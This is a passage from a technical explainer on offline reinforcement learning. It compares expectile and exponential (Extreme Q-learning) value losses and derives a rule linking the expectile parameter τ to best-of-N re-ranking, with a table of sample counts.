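A milder approach from 2025 averages an overestimated training target with a lower expectile of the Q-values in the same state. This might help because the average can cancel symmetric errors while keeping some optimism about rare good actions. For example, the overestimated target could be a 0.9 expectile, averaged equally with a 0.1 expectile. If all actions are equally good and the critic's errors are symmetric, the two estimates are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, so their average is correct. In the guessing game, where the good question is rare, the average is −7.2, which is 0.8 points above the mean. If the good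 question were asked 80% of the time, the average would be 0.8 points below the mean.

### The exponential loss of Extreme Q-learning

Extreme Q-learning, a 2023 algorithm that Omura and colleagues used for comparison, replaces the expectile with an exponential loss. With u = Q − V and a temperature T, the loss is

exp(u/T) − u/T − 1

and the V that minimizes its average is

V = T · log E[exp(Q/T)]

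where E averages over the actions in the state. A high T gives a value near the mean, and a T near zero gives a value near the maximum. In the guessing game, T = 1 gives −5.58, almost the same as the 0.9 expectile of −5.54.

Under the expectile loss, a Q-value 10 points above V pulls V up ten times as hard as one that is 1 point above it. Under the exponential loss with T = 1, it pulls almost 13,000 times as hard, so a single badly overrated action can dominate a training step.

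The exponential loss also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the guessing game were ten times as large, the 0.9 expectile would be ten times as large, but the exponential estimate at T = 1 would be −41.6, or −4.16 on the original scale, close to the maximum of −4. Developers therefore have to adjust T whenever they change the reward scale, but they can keep the same τ.

Omura and colleagues describe a variant that keeps only some terms of the exponential's series expansion, which makes training more stable. With T = 1, the loss becomes u²/2 + u³/6 + ⋯. The first term alone is ordinary squared error, and adding more terms gradually increases the optimism.

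Extreme Q-learning, which uses the original exponential loss, has had mixed results. In the locomotion tests of Omura and colleagues, it scored 564.4, below both the ordinary algorithm and the version with a falling τ. But in the comparison by Han and colleagues, it beat implicit Q-learning on logged data, with totals of 420.9 against 378.0 on AntMaze and 218.6 against 159.8 on kitchen tasks, where their own method scored 209.5. The algorithms differ in more than the loss, so these scores don't show which loss is better.

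### Matching τ to the number of samples

The rough match between the 0.9 expectile and best-of-eight re-ranking on hard tasks extends to a general rule for developers who plan to re-rank N samples at every later step. The rule is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose that a share p of the behaviour policy's actions succeed, and that p is small. The expectile is then approximately p × τ/(1 − τ), while a perfect critic that picks the best of N samples succeeds with a probability of approximately N × p. The two are equal when

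N ≈ τ/(1 − τ), or τ ≈ N/(N + 1)

An expectile parameter of τ = 0.7 corresponds to choosing the best of two or three samples at each later step, τ = 0.8 to the best of four, τ = 0.9 to the best of about nine, and τ = 0.94 to the best of about sixteen.

The approximation becomes poor as success gets more common. Setting the exact expectile equal to the exact best-of-N success rate gives

N = 1 + log(1 + (r − 1)p) / −log(1 − p)

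with r = τ/(1 − τ). These are the resulting numbers of samples:

| Share of actions that succeed | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 69 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

A small mismatch between the critic's estimate and the true success rate can build up over a sequence. If 10% of actions succeed at each step, choosing the best of nine succeeds 61% of the time, while the 0.9 expectile is 0.50. After ten such steps, the true success rate is 7.6 times the critic's estimate.

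The rule also fails for graded rewards. If Q-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the matching number of samples is the square root of τ/(1 − τ), so τ = 0.9 corresponds to three samples instead of nine. The rule also assumes that the generator imitates the log and that the critic always recognizes the best sample. With a less accurate critic, sixteen samples may help only as much as five perfectly ranked ones, so the matching τ is lower.

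If developers re-rank once and then let the generator finish alone, N is 1 at every later step, and the rule gives τ = 0.5. That would make the scores accurate, but a higher τ may still rank candidates better on long tasks where success is rare, because it widens the gaps between their scores. The rule is therefore better for setting a score threshold than for choosing the τ that ranks best.

The published results only loosely test whether τ should match the number of samples. If matching improved rankings, the best τ for the whole-reply critics of Snell and colleagues should have risen as the number of replies rose from four to sixteen. The scores show no such trend, but they differ so little between values of τ that a small effect could be hidden. Biré and colleagues re-ranked three actions at every step. For three actions, the rule gives τ = 0.75 when success is rare, and the exact formula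 gives 0.875 when half the actions succeed. They used 0.7 for the two agents that failed more often and 0.8 for the third. This difference is in the direction the formula predicts, although they chose the values to avoid overconfidence and not to match the number of samples.
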